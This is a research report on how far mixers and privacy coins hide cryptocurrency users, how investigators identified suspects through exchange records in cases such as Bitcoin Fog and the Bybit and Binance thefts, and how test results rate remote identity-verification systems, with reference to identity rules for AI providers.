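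The 61 percent figure could be too high or too low. It includes 1,444 transactions whose IP addresses a commercial database could not classify as proxies or rented servers. Miedema and colleagues counted these as disguised because they did not come from a home or mobile connection. Without them, the figure falls to 51 percent.

The sample also leaves out many of the more careful customers. BestMixer had a second site reachable only through Tor, a network that hides a visitor's IP address by passing traffic through several computers. The wiretap recorded that site properly for only one week, when the site handled 39 percent of all transactions. If that week was typical, the disguised share across both sites was about 75 percent, or 69 percent if the unclassified transactions don't count.

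The hidden site's users were also more careful about payouts. BestMixer let customers split a payout across up to ten output addresses, which makes it harder to follow. In the week with data from both sites, the hidden site's users named an average of 1.66 output addresses per transaction, against 1.38 on the ordinary site. They also moved more money per transaction, $12,455 against $3,857, though the statistical evidence for that difference is borderline. About two thirds of the week's money went through the hidden site, so the share of customers who were careless overstates the share of money that was easy to trace. But 31 of the hidden site's 408 users had also visited the ordinary site with the same customer code.

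Over the whole period, customers used an average of 1.34 output addresses per transaction, and 81 percent of transactions used only one. Customers very likely noticed the option to add more, because BestMixer's order form had a strength meter, like the ones for new passwords, that rose as they added addresses and delays. Those who used one address were not necessarily careless, since someone mixing $225 may reasonably not bother with more. Customers who mixed larger amounts tended to use more addresses, but the correlation was weak (0.23).

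Miedema and colleagues don't say how many people both disguised their connection and used several output addresses. Only 19 percent of transactions had more than one output address, so no more than that share can have had both precautions. If the two habits were unrelated, about 11 percent would have had both.

### Whether careful customers eventually slip

A customer who usually hides well might still make a mistake on one visit. The wiretap had captured IP addresses for 1,835 returning customers on the ordinary site, and 52 percent of them left at least one visit undisguised.

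That is a higher share of consistently careful people than chance would produce. If customers had decided afresh each time, with a 61 percent chance of using a disguise, no more than 37 percent would have used one every time, since each of them made at least two transactions. People seem to have been mostly one kind or the other. Between 36 and 43 percent of the returning customers never used a disguise at all. (The range comes from a conflict in the published counts, which put the number who did so only sometimes at either 162 or 288.)

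Repeated use therefore exposes fewer people than the average error rate suggests, much as repeated payments to an unlabeled cluster don't improve a tracing company's chances. But the exceptions are valuable to investigators. Miedema and colleagues found 174 returning customers who left exactly one transaction undisguised. BestMixer had given customers codes so that they would not get their own coins back, and each customer's code linked the undisguised transaction to all their others.

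Without the mixer's records, the same customers were much harder to follow. In a Delft master's thesis, *Beyond the Blend*, De Haan (2025) used seized BestMixer data to test whether the way coins moved before mixing could predict how they would move afterwards. The best model picked one of five patterns correctly 48 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Such a prediction can shorten an investigator's list of likely addresses, but it is far from identifying a single suspect because each pattern covers a whole category of customers.

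All of this behavior predates the first US sanctions on a mixer. Miedema and colleagues expect their results to hold today because current mixers offer much the same options. That argument isn't very convincing, since several well-publicized arrests could have made customers more careful even if the options stayed the same.

### Linking deposits and withdrawals on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash has no central server that police could wiretap, so researchers have to look for users' mistakes on the public ledger. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) did this in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* for Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, from the program's launch on each until August 2024. They first looked for addresses that had both deposited and withdrawn, then for direct transfers between a depositing address and a withdrawing one. For the remaining addresses, they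 matched each deposit with the earliest withdrawal in the blocks that followed.

They estimate that the first two rules together account for 5.1 to 12.6 percent of withdrawals, and that timing adds another 15 to 22 percentage points. Their counts for individual pools add up to slightly different figures, which the table gives as shares of all withdrawals.

| Blockchain | Same address | Direct transfer | Timing | Total |
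|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 8.2% | 4.5% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 2.8% | 3.3% | 15.0% | 21.1% |
| Polygon | 4.9% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 34.7% |

A shared address is strong evidence because one person normally holds its key. A direct transfer is weaker evidence because two strangers who both use Tornado Cash may also do business with each other. Cristodaro and colleagues drew random groups of addresses on Ethereum, and the median group had 1,511 transfers among its members. Some of the roughly 7,800 Ethereum withdrawals they linked through direct transfers could therefore have been linked by coincidence.

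The timing matches are much less certain. Suppose five people deposit in the morning, and five others who deposited last month withdraw in the afternoon. The rule could pair all ten of them, and every pair would be wrong. It finds the right person only if customers tend to withdraw quickly and few others are withdrawing at the same time. The paper calls the rule "speculative". Its abstract says that statistical tests support the timing matches, but the test the paper describes covers only the direct transfers. The error rate of the timing rule, which produces most of the headline 34.7 percent, is therefore unknown.

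The timing rule also matched about 41 percent of withdrawals from Ethereum's smallest pool, which takes deposits of 0.1 ether, but only 9 percent from the 100-ether pool. People with little at stake may be in more of a hurry, but this is a guess, because the rule can't separate haste from coincidence.

Most withdrawals matched none of the three rules. Some of those customers were careful, but others may have made a mistake that the rules don't look for, or happened to withdraw when many others did. The share linked by the first two rules is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of how many were careless. A link also only connects one address to another, so investigators still need something like an exchange's customer file to get a name. The deposit is usually more useful for that than the withdrawal, because it shows where the coins came from.

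### Customers who came for the rewards

People who moved large sums through Tornado Cash were not always careful to hide. On Ethereum, users sent 13 percent of withdrawals from the 100-ether pool to an address they had also used for deposits, compared with 4 percent from the 10-ether pool. This may be partly because some of them weren't trying to hide.

From late 2020, Tornado Cash paid customers in its own tokens for leaving their deposits in place, hoping to attract more people and so give everyone a bigger crowd to hide in. Wang, Chaliasos and colleagues (2023), in *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, found that the rewards attracted people who cared little about privacy. The 1,141 addresses that collected rewards had deposited 532,300 ether, about 15 percent of the total.

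To measure the effect on everyone else, Wang and colleagues removed depositors whose reused addresses showed they had already withdrawn their money, then calculated how much this improved an outsider's chance of guessing the right depositor. The chance rose by 7 percent on average before the rewards and by 13.5 percent afterwards. In a pool that appears to have 1,000 depositors, an outsider could rule out about 65 of them before the rewards and about 119 afterwards.

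The rewards also helped reveal some withdrawals directly, because a customer's points depended on how long the deposit stayed in the pool. Anyone who knew the points and the date of the deposit could work out the date of the withdrawal. This was enough to find possible withdrawals for 104 of the addresses used both to make a deposit and to collect rewards.

By combining five rules, Wang and colleagues could cut the number of deposit addresses that might be behind a withdrawal by an average of 27 percent for Tornado Cash and 46 percent for Typhoon, a smaller mixer on BNB Smart Chain. Tornado Cash's 100-ether pool had 6,433 depositing addresses, so a 27 percent cut would still leave about 4,700. Most customers had also taken the basic precaution of withdrawing to an address with no ether in it, as about 85 percent of withdrawing addresses were empty beforehand.

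### CoinJoin wallets and Monero

CoinJoin wallets let people mix bitcoin without giving their coins to a central service, by arranging the joint payments that can mislead the co-spend rule. Each coin that comes out of the mix is hidden among the others of the same value. Stütz, Stockinger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adoption and Actual Privacy of Decentralized CoinJoin Implementations in Bitcoin* that if one person owns several of those coins, there are fewer possible owners than coins. Users also make mistakes after mixing. If someone spends two mixed coins in a single ordinary payment, the co-spend rule links them again.

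*Analysis of input-output mappings in coinjoin transactions with arbitrary values* (Gavenda, Svenda and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such merging shrinks the crowd that mixer users hide in. The loss was 30 to 50 percent for the wallet service Whirlpool, 25 to 40 percent for most of the life of Wasabi's first version, and generally under 20 percent for its second version. Most of the loss happened on the first day after mixing, and hardly any after a year. These figures overstate the real loss because they count every merge as useful to an analyst.

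Gavenda and colleagues attribute the better result for Wasabi's second version to how often its users' coins go through further rounds of mixing. They also tried to list every way of matching the coins going in with the coins coming out. They could do this for a few small transactions, but typical large ones had far too many possible matches for a computer to list. They conclude that finding the right owner is still very difficult, even after taking users' mistakes into account.

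Monero's privacy is built in, so it depends less on how careful its users are. Each payment lists 16 coins that it might be spending, and 15 are decoys, so a blind guess should be right 6.25 percent of the time. *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability* (Hinteregger and Haslhofer, 2018) found that most payments were traceable before Monero required a minimum number of decoys, but only a small fraction were after the changes of 2017.

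The worst later leak came from a programming error. Monero makes people wait ten blocks before they can spend a coin they have received. From April 2019, and possibly earlier, until April 2023, the software behind several popular wallets never picked a decoy that was exactly ten blocks old, so if one coin in a payment's list of possible coins was that age, it was almost certainly the real one. *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (Hammad and Victor, 2024) used this rule to identify the real coin in about 1.37 million payments. On a test network where the answers were known, the rule was right in all but 2 of 92,954 cases. The people it exposed had spent their money promptly with standard software, so traceable payments don't always indicate carelessness.

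After applying all their methods, Hammad and Victor found that the average payment in October 2023 still had more than 14 plausible coins out of 16. Rucknium (2025), a pseudonymous researcher, reports much weaker privacy. Someone who always picks the most likely coin would be right 23.5 percent of the time, as if guessing at random among only 4.2 coins.

The two results are compatible. Hammad and Victor counted the coins they could not rule out, while Rucknium also asked which of those were most likely to be the real one. The Monero Project (2025) compares the candidates to 16 racehorses that are not equally fast. Monero's wallets still choose decoys based on how people spent their coins in Monero's first three years, and spending habits have changed since. Rucknium estimates that with better-chosen decoys, the guess would succeed only 7.6 percent of the time.

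A success rate of 23.5 percent is still poor for tracing, since an investigator who has to guess right three times in a row would succeed about 1.3 percent of the time. Other evidence could improve those odds. *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tracing payments through the network traffic of computers that send them over Tor, without relying on the ledger.

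The estimate may soon be out of date. The community site monero.how describes an upgrade that would hide each coin among more than 100 million others instead of 15. The upgrade was still pending in May 2026, when Berman warned users about one of its side effects in *Deprecating Monero's Custom Transaction Unlock Time* (2026).

### Clues outside the blockchain

People can also lose their anonymity when they, or a company they dealt with, disclose information elsewhere. When the cryptocurrency lender Celsius went bankrupt in 2022, documents in the case listed customers by name, with the date, currency and exact amount of their transactions. The documents left out blockchain addresses, but anyone could look for matching payments on the ledger.

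Smirnov, Schmid and Victor (2026), in *Pseudonymity at Risk*, simulated such a search using public deposits to Celsius, without the leaked names. The date, currency and exact amount together narrowed the search to a single address for 85.7 percent of depositors. The amount alone was enough in 75 percent of cases, but the date alone almost never was. Pools with fixed deposit sizes, like Tornado Cash's, remove the amount as a clue, but several dates together can still identify an address. Among Ethereum addresses without very heavy use, knowing ten days on which an address was active was enough to single it out 59 percent of the time.

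People volunteer this kind of information too. Smirnov and colleagues had a language model search 10,000 posts about cryptocurrency on X, and about 24 percent contained at least one clue. Nearly half of the clues only named a currency the writer held or had moved, which rules out very little. The study covers Ethereum users in general and assumes that each has only one address, so its percentages would probably be lower for people who mix their coins. It does suggest that even someone who makes no mistakes on the ledger may depend on how well an exchange guards its files to stay hidden.

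### The careless share and who is missing from it

A reasonable estimate is that a quarter to a half of the people who pay a mixer to hide them leave a usable lead in the mixer's own records. The lower end is the probable share of undisguised transactions across both BestMixer sites, and the upper end is the share of returning customers on the ordinary site who left at least one visit undisguised. An outsider with only the public ledger would do worse. On Tornado Cash, the two more reliable rules linked about one withdrawal in ten.

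Misusers in general are probably more careless than mixer users, who have already taken the trouble to find a mixer. Wang and colleagues checked 6,611 addresses that others had labeled as belonging to scams or attacks, and only 205, about 3 percent, had dealt directly with Tornado Cash. Many of the others may have used another mixer or first moved their coins through an intermediate address, so 97 percent is far too high an estimate of those who didn't hide. Still, a good number probably never tried to.

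The samples also include people with no crime to hide, who may take fewer precautions because they have less to fear from the police. The samples probably miss some of the most careful criminals too, since anyone who doubts a mixer's promise to delete its records has good reason to avoid using it.

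## Criminal cases: who was identified and how

A lead such as an undisguised internet connection is useful only if investigators can link it to a name. In five well-documented cases against careless or partly careless people, an exchange's records helped make that link, although two of the cases took more than nine years. After the two largest North Korean thefts, the FBI blamed North Korea within days without relying on anyone's identity records, but it announced no arrests.

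The times in the table run from the start of the crime to the first arrest, search or public accusation, because investigators seldom say when they first identified a suspect.

| Case | Earliest public link to a name | Did an exchange's identity file help? | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome to Video, operator | An internet address that his own site exposed | Yes, as confirmation | 2 years 9 months | Prison |
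| Welcome to Video, users | Payments from exchange accounts | Yes | Up to 4 years | At least 337 arrests |
| Twitter hack | A leaked forum database | Yes, for two helpers | 16 days | Organizer served time in custody |
| James Zhong | A transfer of about $800 to an exchange | Yes | 9 years | Prison; over 50,000 bitcoin seized |
| Bitfinex launderers | Exchange accounts and gift cards in their own names | Yes | 5½ years | Prison; about 79% of the stolen bitcoin seized |
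| Bitcoin Fog | Payment for the site's web address | Yes | 9½ years | Prison; about 1,345 bitcoin forfeited |
| Bybit theft | FBI attribution to North Korea | No | 5 days | No announced arrests; under 4% frozen after two months |
| Binance theft | FBI attribution to North Korea | No | 2 days | No announced arrests; nearly half frozen, seized or returned |
| US helper of North Korean remote workers | Company laptops sent to her home | No exchange needed | 3 years | Prison |

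### Names left at exchanges

Welcome to Video sold recordings of child sexual abuse for bitcoin from 2015 to 2018. The site gave each user a separate payment address, and many users paid directly from exchange accounts in their own names. Investigators therefore needed little clustering before they could ask the exchanges for customer files. By October 2019, when US prosecutors announced the case, police around the world had arrested at least 337 users.

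The site's operator, Son Jong-woo, made a different mistake by letting his web pages expose an IP address that led to his home in South Korea. Undercover agents then paid the site and traced the payments to an exchange account in his name. Police arrested him in March 2018. He served 18 months in South Korea, where a court later refused to extradite him to the United States.

Prosecutors said police had also rescued at least 23 children whom users of the site were abusing at the time. Identifying people after they misuse a service can therefore stop ongoing harm.

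On July 15, 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others, and promised to double any bitcoin that followers sent. They collected about $118,000. According to FBI affidavits made public 16 days later, agents identified two helpers, Mason Sheppard and Nima Fazeli, from their exchange accounts. Both had used OGUsers, a forum for trading desirable account names, whose user records and private messages had leaked a few months before. Agents used the leaked data to connect the men's nicknames to email and bitcoin addresses, and then to exchange accounts that the men had verified with their own driver's licenses. Florida prosecutors charged the organizer, Graham Ivan Clark, then 17, who later accepted three years in custody.

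Exchanges also limited the damage during the hack. New York's financial regulator found that they blocked more than $1 million in payments to the hackers, around ten times what the hackers received. The exchanges refused to send coins to the addresses in the fraudulent tweets, which didn't require knowing who owned those addresses.

In September 2012, James Zhong used a flaw in the withdrawal system of Silk Road, an online drug market, to take about 50,000 bitcoin, and he left most of them alone for years. CNBC later reported that he had sent about $800 to an account in his own name at an exchange that checked identities. He had also called his local police in 2019 to report that a burglar had stolen some of his bitcoin, so the exchange may not have been the only lead. When agents searched his house in Georgia in November 2021, they found 50,676 bitcoin, then worth over $3.36 billion, on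 devices in a floor safe and a popcorn tin. A judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

Ilya Lichtenstein stole 119,754 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in August 2016, when they were worth about $71 million, and laundered part of them with his wife, Heather Morgan. According to the criminal complaint, the couple sent coins through AlphaBay, another drug market, and through exchange accounts opened under other people's names. But some of the money then went to accounts in their own names, and some paid for gift cards that they redeemed in their own names.

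Exchanges' identity checks had some effect before the arrests. One exchange asked the holders of several suspicious accounts for more identification and froze the remaining funds when they did not provide it. Another asked Morgan where her bitcoin had come from. She said Lichtenstein had given it to her, and the exchange had no easy way to check this.

In early 2022, agents decrypted a file in Lichtenstein's online storage that held the keys to about 94,000 of the stolen bitcoin, by then worth $3.6 billion. They arrested the couple about a week later. Prosecutors charged them with laundering, not with the theft. Tracing the coins had led agents to the people handling the money, but who had stolen it was not publicly settled until Lichtenstein admitted to the hack when he pleaded guilty in August 2023. He was sentenced to five years in prison and Morgan to 18 months.

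### The operator of Bitcoin Fog

Roman Sterlingov was accused of running a bitcoin mixer. In 2011, before the mixer had any customers, someone paid for its ordinary web address. Investigators traced that payment back through several accounts to one in Sterlingov's own name at Mt. Gox, then the largest bitcoin exchange. He said he had only ever used the mixer, and the jury had to decide whether the chain of accounts and the other evidence showed more than that.

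Prosecutors presented Bitcoin Fog as a service for drug markets, and the Justice Department says its largest users were historically Silk Road, AlphaBay and three other markets. According to government figures reported by L33tz and Baydakova, $78 million of the $336 million that passed through the mixer, or 23 percent, was connected to such markets. The rest may include money from other crimes or from people who just wanted privacy.

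The sentencing judge ordered Sterlingov to forfeit about $395.6 million, a higher estimate of the money laundered. This is the amount he owes, not the amount the government recovered. He also lost his claim to the mixer's own wallet, which held about 1,345 bitcoin, worth over $103 million at the time.

Sterlingov's appeal was partly about where the United States could try him. Prosecutors tied Bitcoin Fog, which was run from abroad, to Washington, D.C., through undercover agents who had used it there. TodayOnChain's *Bitcoin Fog appeal tests DOJ theory* summarizes the defense's objection that agents could create such a link anywhere. The appeals court found the connection adequate, Law360 reports. Agents arrested Sterlingov at Los Angeles airport. For someone who runs a service from abroad, being within reach of arrest may therefore matter more than where the servers are.

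Sterlingov's name was in the exchange's records. The Justice Department therefore overstated the ledger's role when it said, after the sentencing, that the trial had shown that police can identify an address's owner "by analyzing the blockchain".

### Collecting a name and checking it

Exchange records contributed to all five cases, but it is less clear how much the exchanges' identity checks did. Zhong, Morgan and Sterlingov gave their real names. In 2011 a customer could open an account at Mt. Gox by entering a name, without showing any identification. In Egan and Heim's terms, this is identification without verification, and it was enough to catch Sterlingov, who later ran a mixer for a decade.

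Verification probably mattered more in the Twitter case. Sheppard and Fazeli used nicknames on the forum and might have done the same at the exchanges if nobody had asked for a license. Verification also stopped the couple from using the extra Bitfinex accounts once the exchange asked for proof of identity. That cost the launderers some money, but it gave investigators no name to attach to the accounts.

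Even an exchange account under a false name can hold useful records. In *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3*, a survey of laundering methods, Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas (2025) list IP addresses, device fingerprints (technical details that distinguish one computer or phone from another) and activity logs among the data that investigators can get from exchanges by legal process. They write that each source is incomplete and that investigators have to combine them. In every case described here, investigators also used a forum leak, a web address, a gift card or a police report, and the exchange's records alone might have seemed unremarkable.

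Because the ledger is permanent, investigators could use a suspect's mistake almost regardless of when he made it. Zhong made his about eight years after the theft, and Sterlingov made his about nine years before his arrest. A company that deletes its customer logs after two years, as an AI provider might, would have had nothing to give the agents who arrested Sterlingov.

### North Korea's theft from Bybit

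On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, mostly ether, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Five days later the FBI publicly blamed North Korea and a hacking operation it calls TraderTraitor. An independent investigator known as ZachXBT had already pointed out that some of the coins had mixed with the proceeds of an earlier theft. This kind of attribution uses the ledger to connect one crime to another, which can indicate that the same group committed both but doesn't reveal anyone's name.

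Tracing the coins did not bring many of them back. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published running totals:

| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| April 21 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

"Gone dark" means that the coins had passed through mixers and other services where Bybit could no longer follow them. In one month, a fifth of the money went dark, while the frozen share rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Bybit had also offered rewards for information and received 5,443 reports in the first two months, of which 70 were valid.

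In August 2026, long after the coins had moved, Bybit announced that it had sued North Korea and the country's best-known hacking organization, the Lazarus Group (*Bybit Sues North Korea and Lazarus Group*, 2026). It also said that a court had ordered a freeze on stolen assets. Such an order is useful if the coins are at a company that obeys the court, but it can't freeze coins at a private address, because whoever has the key can still move them.

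### The larger theft from Binance

On about October 29, 2026, the same operation took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, which Binance's chief executive said made the attack harder to investigate. The FBI still accused North Korea two days later, according to Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

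The freezing went much better than it had for Bybit. The Secret Service said it had worked with companies to freeze a significant part of the money within minutes. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) cites blockchain security experts who put the frozen total at about $3 billion by November 2. Three weeks later, the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) put the total frozen, seized or returned at over $2.9 billion. Coin prices change, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest almost all of the freezing happened in the first few days.

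Speed must explain part of the improvement over Bybit, and the type of coin may also have mattered. A company that issues a stablecoin, a coin tied to the value of the dollar, can usually freeze it anywhere, but no company can freeze ether at a private address. The FBI saw the thieves converting the stolen coins mainly into ether.

Freezing the money did not return it to Binance. On November 23 the Justice Department asked a court to forfeit $1.1 billion of it, which would transfer ownership to the government so that it could return the money. Binance received the first large sum, $28 million, on December 2, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). That is less than half of one percent of what it lost.

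The laundering was largely automatic. The tracing company Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions on 11 blockchains, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic warned that checking each wallet only once would not work, because a wallet could pass and then receive stolen coins a few hours later. An identity check done only at sign-up has a similar weakness. Some of the trading services involved said they had no central operator and could not block anyone.

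The people moving the coins may not be North Korean either. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers in exchange for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen. If Barnhart is right, even an investigator who traces the coins perfectly will find a launderer after the thieves have been paid.

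### Charges without arrests

American prosecutors have sometimes named individual North Koreans. In February 2021 they charged three hackers with stealing and extorting more than $1.3 billion, according to The Record's *U.S. Authorities Take Sweeping Actions Against North Korean Hacking Operations*. One of the three, Park Jin Hyok, already faced charges from 2018. Investigators had connected him to the attacks in that earlier case largely through email and social media accounts, so even a state's hackers leave links between their aliases and their real names. But North Korea doesn't hand over its hackers, so the second set of charges didn't bring Park any closer to trial.

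In a smaller case, prosecutors in Georgia charged four North Koreans with stealing over $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two companies. The group sent the coins through Tornado Cash and then to exchange accounts opened with fake Malaysian identity documents, according to The Block's *North Koreans posed as US citizens to steal crypto and data*. The exchanges' customer files therefore contained the wrong names. Investigators still identified the four, who remained fugitives.

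There is also little sign that naming the group deterred it. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the Bybit theft in February 2025. It has since blamed the group for taking nearly $300 million from KelpDAO, another crypto company, in April 2026, and then for the Binance theft. Sanctions and blocked addresses may have raised the group's costs, but the thefts grew larger.

### Remote workers and their American helpers

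North Korea also earns money by getting its programmers hired for remote jobs at American companies under other people's names. Helpers in the United States receive the employers' laptops and keep them running at home, so the programmers appear to be working from there. Investigators call a home full of these machines a laptop farm.

These workers have to pass an identity check to get the job, and many do. KnowBe4, a security training company, described hiring one in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. When the laptop arrived, the worker began loading malicious software onto it. KnowBe4's security team noticed and cut off the machine within about 25 minutes. Monitoring caught someone the identity check had missed, but a worker who simply did the job and sent the salary home would have been much harder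 to notice.

The largest known American helper was Christina Chapman of Arizona. Her operation used 68 stolen identities to place workers at 309 American businesses and brought in about $17 million. It began in October 2020, and agents who searched her home three years later seized more than 90 laptops. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

Other helpers lent their own identities. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by four more Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker. One of the Americans, who was in the US Army at the time, received at least $51,397, and two others received about $3,450 and $4,500. An employer who checked those three men's documents would have found them genuine.

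Enforcement reaches the helpers much more easily than the workers. In a nationwide action in June 2025, authorities searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, after North Korean workers had found jobs at more than 100 companies. The action led to two indictments and the arrest of one alleged American helper, MeriTalk reports. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official warned anyone hosting a laptop farm that police would be "waiting for you". That threat is credible to a helper in Arizona, but the remote programmer only needs to find another helper.

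An identity rule for AI could work in a similar way. If someone in the United States passes a selfie check for someone abroad who misuses the account, the provider has the helper's real name and the police can arrest the helper. That may discourage people from taking these checks for others. But finding the helper won't necessarily lead police to the person using the account, who may have dealt with the helper only through messages.

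### Solved cases and the missing denominator

Nobody can work out a detection rate from cases like these, since most are known only because somebody solved them. Suppose 100 people steal cryptocurrency, and 40 of them make a mistake that links them to an exchange account. Investigators identify half of those 40 and one in 20 of the other 60. The thief made such a mistake in 20 of the 23 solved cases, or 87 percent. Someone who read only the court records would conclude that nearly every thief makes one, when in this example 60 of the 100 did not and 77 were never identified.

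The accounts of the solved cases can mislead too. Prosecutors present the evidence they need to win, which isn't always the evidence that first made someone a suspect. An informant or an intelligence agency may have supplied a name that the exchange's file later confirmed. The table's second column therefore lists the earliest links that became public, and it may overstate the exchanges' role.

There doesn't seem to be a published clearance rate for cryptocurrency crime, meaning the share of known offenses for which police identify or charge somebody. The FBI's internet crime center received about 150,000 complaints involving cryptocurrency in 2024, but there is apparently no public count of how many led to a suspect.

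The nearest substitute covers cybercrime in general. The think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that about three in every 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI's center led to an arrest, or perhaps one in 2,000 if unreported incidents were included. These rates are a poor guide to a criminal's risk of arrest. If a single fraudster has 1,000 victims and goes to prison, the arrest rate per incident is 0.1 percent, even though the only fraudster was caught. Tracing has also improved since 2018.

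The share of customers arrested is easier to estimate for Welcome to Video, because police seized the server and could count the customers. South Korean authorities put the number of paying members at about 4,000. If everyone arrested had paid, the 337 arrests announced in October 2019 would be about 8 percent of them. Conditions for tracing were close to ideal, because users paid from exchange accounts, often in their own names, and police in many countries treated the crime as urgent.

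The share of users whom investigators could identify is probably higher than 8 percent. Some arrests came later, and police may have had names they never acted on, perhaps because the user lived in a country that didn't cooperate or because a single old payment was too little for a warrant. The figure is still a useful correction to the impression the case gives, because even when the ledger and the exchange files work almost as intended, someone has to open each file, find the person and make the arrest.

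The share of stolen money attributed to somebody is much higher for large thefts. Chainalysis blames North Korea for almost 90 percent of the losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026, according to Greig. That attribution is one company's judgment, which is weaker evidence than a conviction. A few very large thefts also dominate the figure. Binance alone accounts for nearly half of the more than $13 billion in losses that Chainalysis attributes to suspected North Korean hacks since 2021. The percentage could be this high even if nobody had investigated hundreds of smaller thefts.

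## Experiments on identity checks and the price of false identities

Criminal cases can't show how often an identity check fails, because nobody knows how many people got past one unnoticed. Experimenters avoid this problem by supplying the fake documents and false customers themselves. In a US government trial in 2025, the best of seven document checkers accepted fewer than 1 percent of fake IDs, but five of the seven accepted more than the government considered tolerable. When researchers posed as customers, about one in ten of their requests for a shell company brought an offer with no identity check. A misuser can also pay a real person to take the check, and better software would not prevent this.

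### The four steps of a remote check

In a typical remote check, a new customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. The verification company then runs up to four tests:

1. The document check looks for signs of a fake. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), an industry standard, distinguishes tampered documents, which are genuine ones that someone has altered, from counterfeits, which someone other than the issuing authority has made. It also covers whether the original physical document is present.
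2. The live-face check looks for a real person in front of the camera, as opposed to a photo, a mask or a recording.
3. The match compares the selfie with the photo on the document.
4. The database lookup compares the name and document number with outside records, such as a government register or a list of lost passports.

Each step addresses a different fraud, and a company that leaves one out has a gap the others don't fill.

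| Fraud | Steps that may catch it |
|---|---|
| A counterfeit or altered document with the fraudster's own photo | Document check, database lookup |
| A stolen genuine document | Match; database lookup if the owner reported the theft |
| A stolen document plus an imitation of its owner's face | Live-face check; database lookup if the owner reported the theft |
| An invented person with convincing papers | Document check, database lookup |
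| A real person who takes the check for somebody else | None |

CNN reported in 2024 that fraudsters in Hong Kong had used eight identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts, and that AI-made faces had fooled face recognition at least 20 times. The cards' owners had reported all eight as lost, so a lender that checked the cards against an up-to-date list of lost ones might have stopped the applications without having to detect the fake faces.

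Every step can accept a fraud (false acceptance) or turn away an honest person (false rejection). The software usually produces a score, and the company chooses the cutoff. A stricter cutoff reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A program that rejected everybody would have no false acceptances, so one error rate is almost meaningless without the other.

### Tests of document checks

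The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial systems at a site in Maryland. It withheld the detailed results of its first round of document tests to avoid helping fraudsters. Arun Vemury, who works on the trials at DHS, would say only that the error rates were "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

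DHS did release results for the 2025 round, without the vendors' names. The tests used IDs from Maryland and California, and fakes supplied through one of the department's investigative labs. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives both error rates for two of the seven systems. Figures for a third come from Microblink, a vendor that says it was the only one to meet every threshold. That claim is consistent with the results for the best system in the trial.

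| System | Fake IDs accepted | Genuine IDs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| System 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| System 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |

System 5 was the easiest on honest users, but it let through about one fake ID in seven. System 4 passed fake IDs at a higher rate than genuine ones.

The gap between good and bad systems widens if applicants can try again. If each new fake had an independent chance of passing, a fraudster making five attempts would have a 52 percent chance of getting past System 5 and about a 4 percent chance of getting past Microblink's system. In practice the attempts aren't independent, since five fakes from one source may share the same flaw. A provider such as Anthropic, which allows several attempts, still has good reason to check how many times an applicant failed before passing.

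IDs from two states are also a narrow sample for companies with customers worldwide. In the earlier round, error rates depended on which state had issued the ID and which phone took the picture, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. A checker that does well on a California license may do badly on a type of passport it has rarely processed.

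### Tests of live-face checks and matching

In early 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, tested software that detects face spoofing. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 programs from 45 developers, tested on about 20,000 spoofing attempts and 21,000 genuine images. Several programs detected every attempt to impersonate someone with a printed photo or a tablet screen, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of genuine images.

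Other attacks were much harder to detect. For one type, which NIST kept secret, the best program missed 13 percent of attempts at the same 1 percent false alarm rate. To miss only 1 percent of these attempts, a company would have had to flag at least 20 percent of its honest users. Averaging the scores of four good programs beat the best single program on every type of impersonation, so a company could fix some of the weakness by paying several vendors.

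DHS's 2025 trial tested 18 live-face systems. Six were active, meaning the user has to do something for the camera, and 12 were passive. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system, from Paravision, met the limit for missed attacks. It missed 1.7 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged under 0.5 percent of genuine users. One active system missed no attacks but flagged about 6 percent of genuine users.

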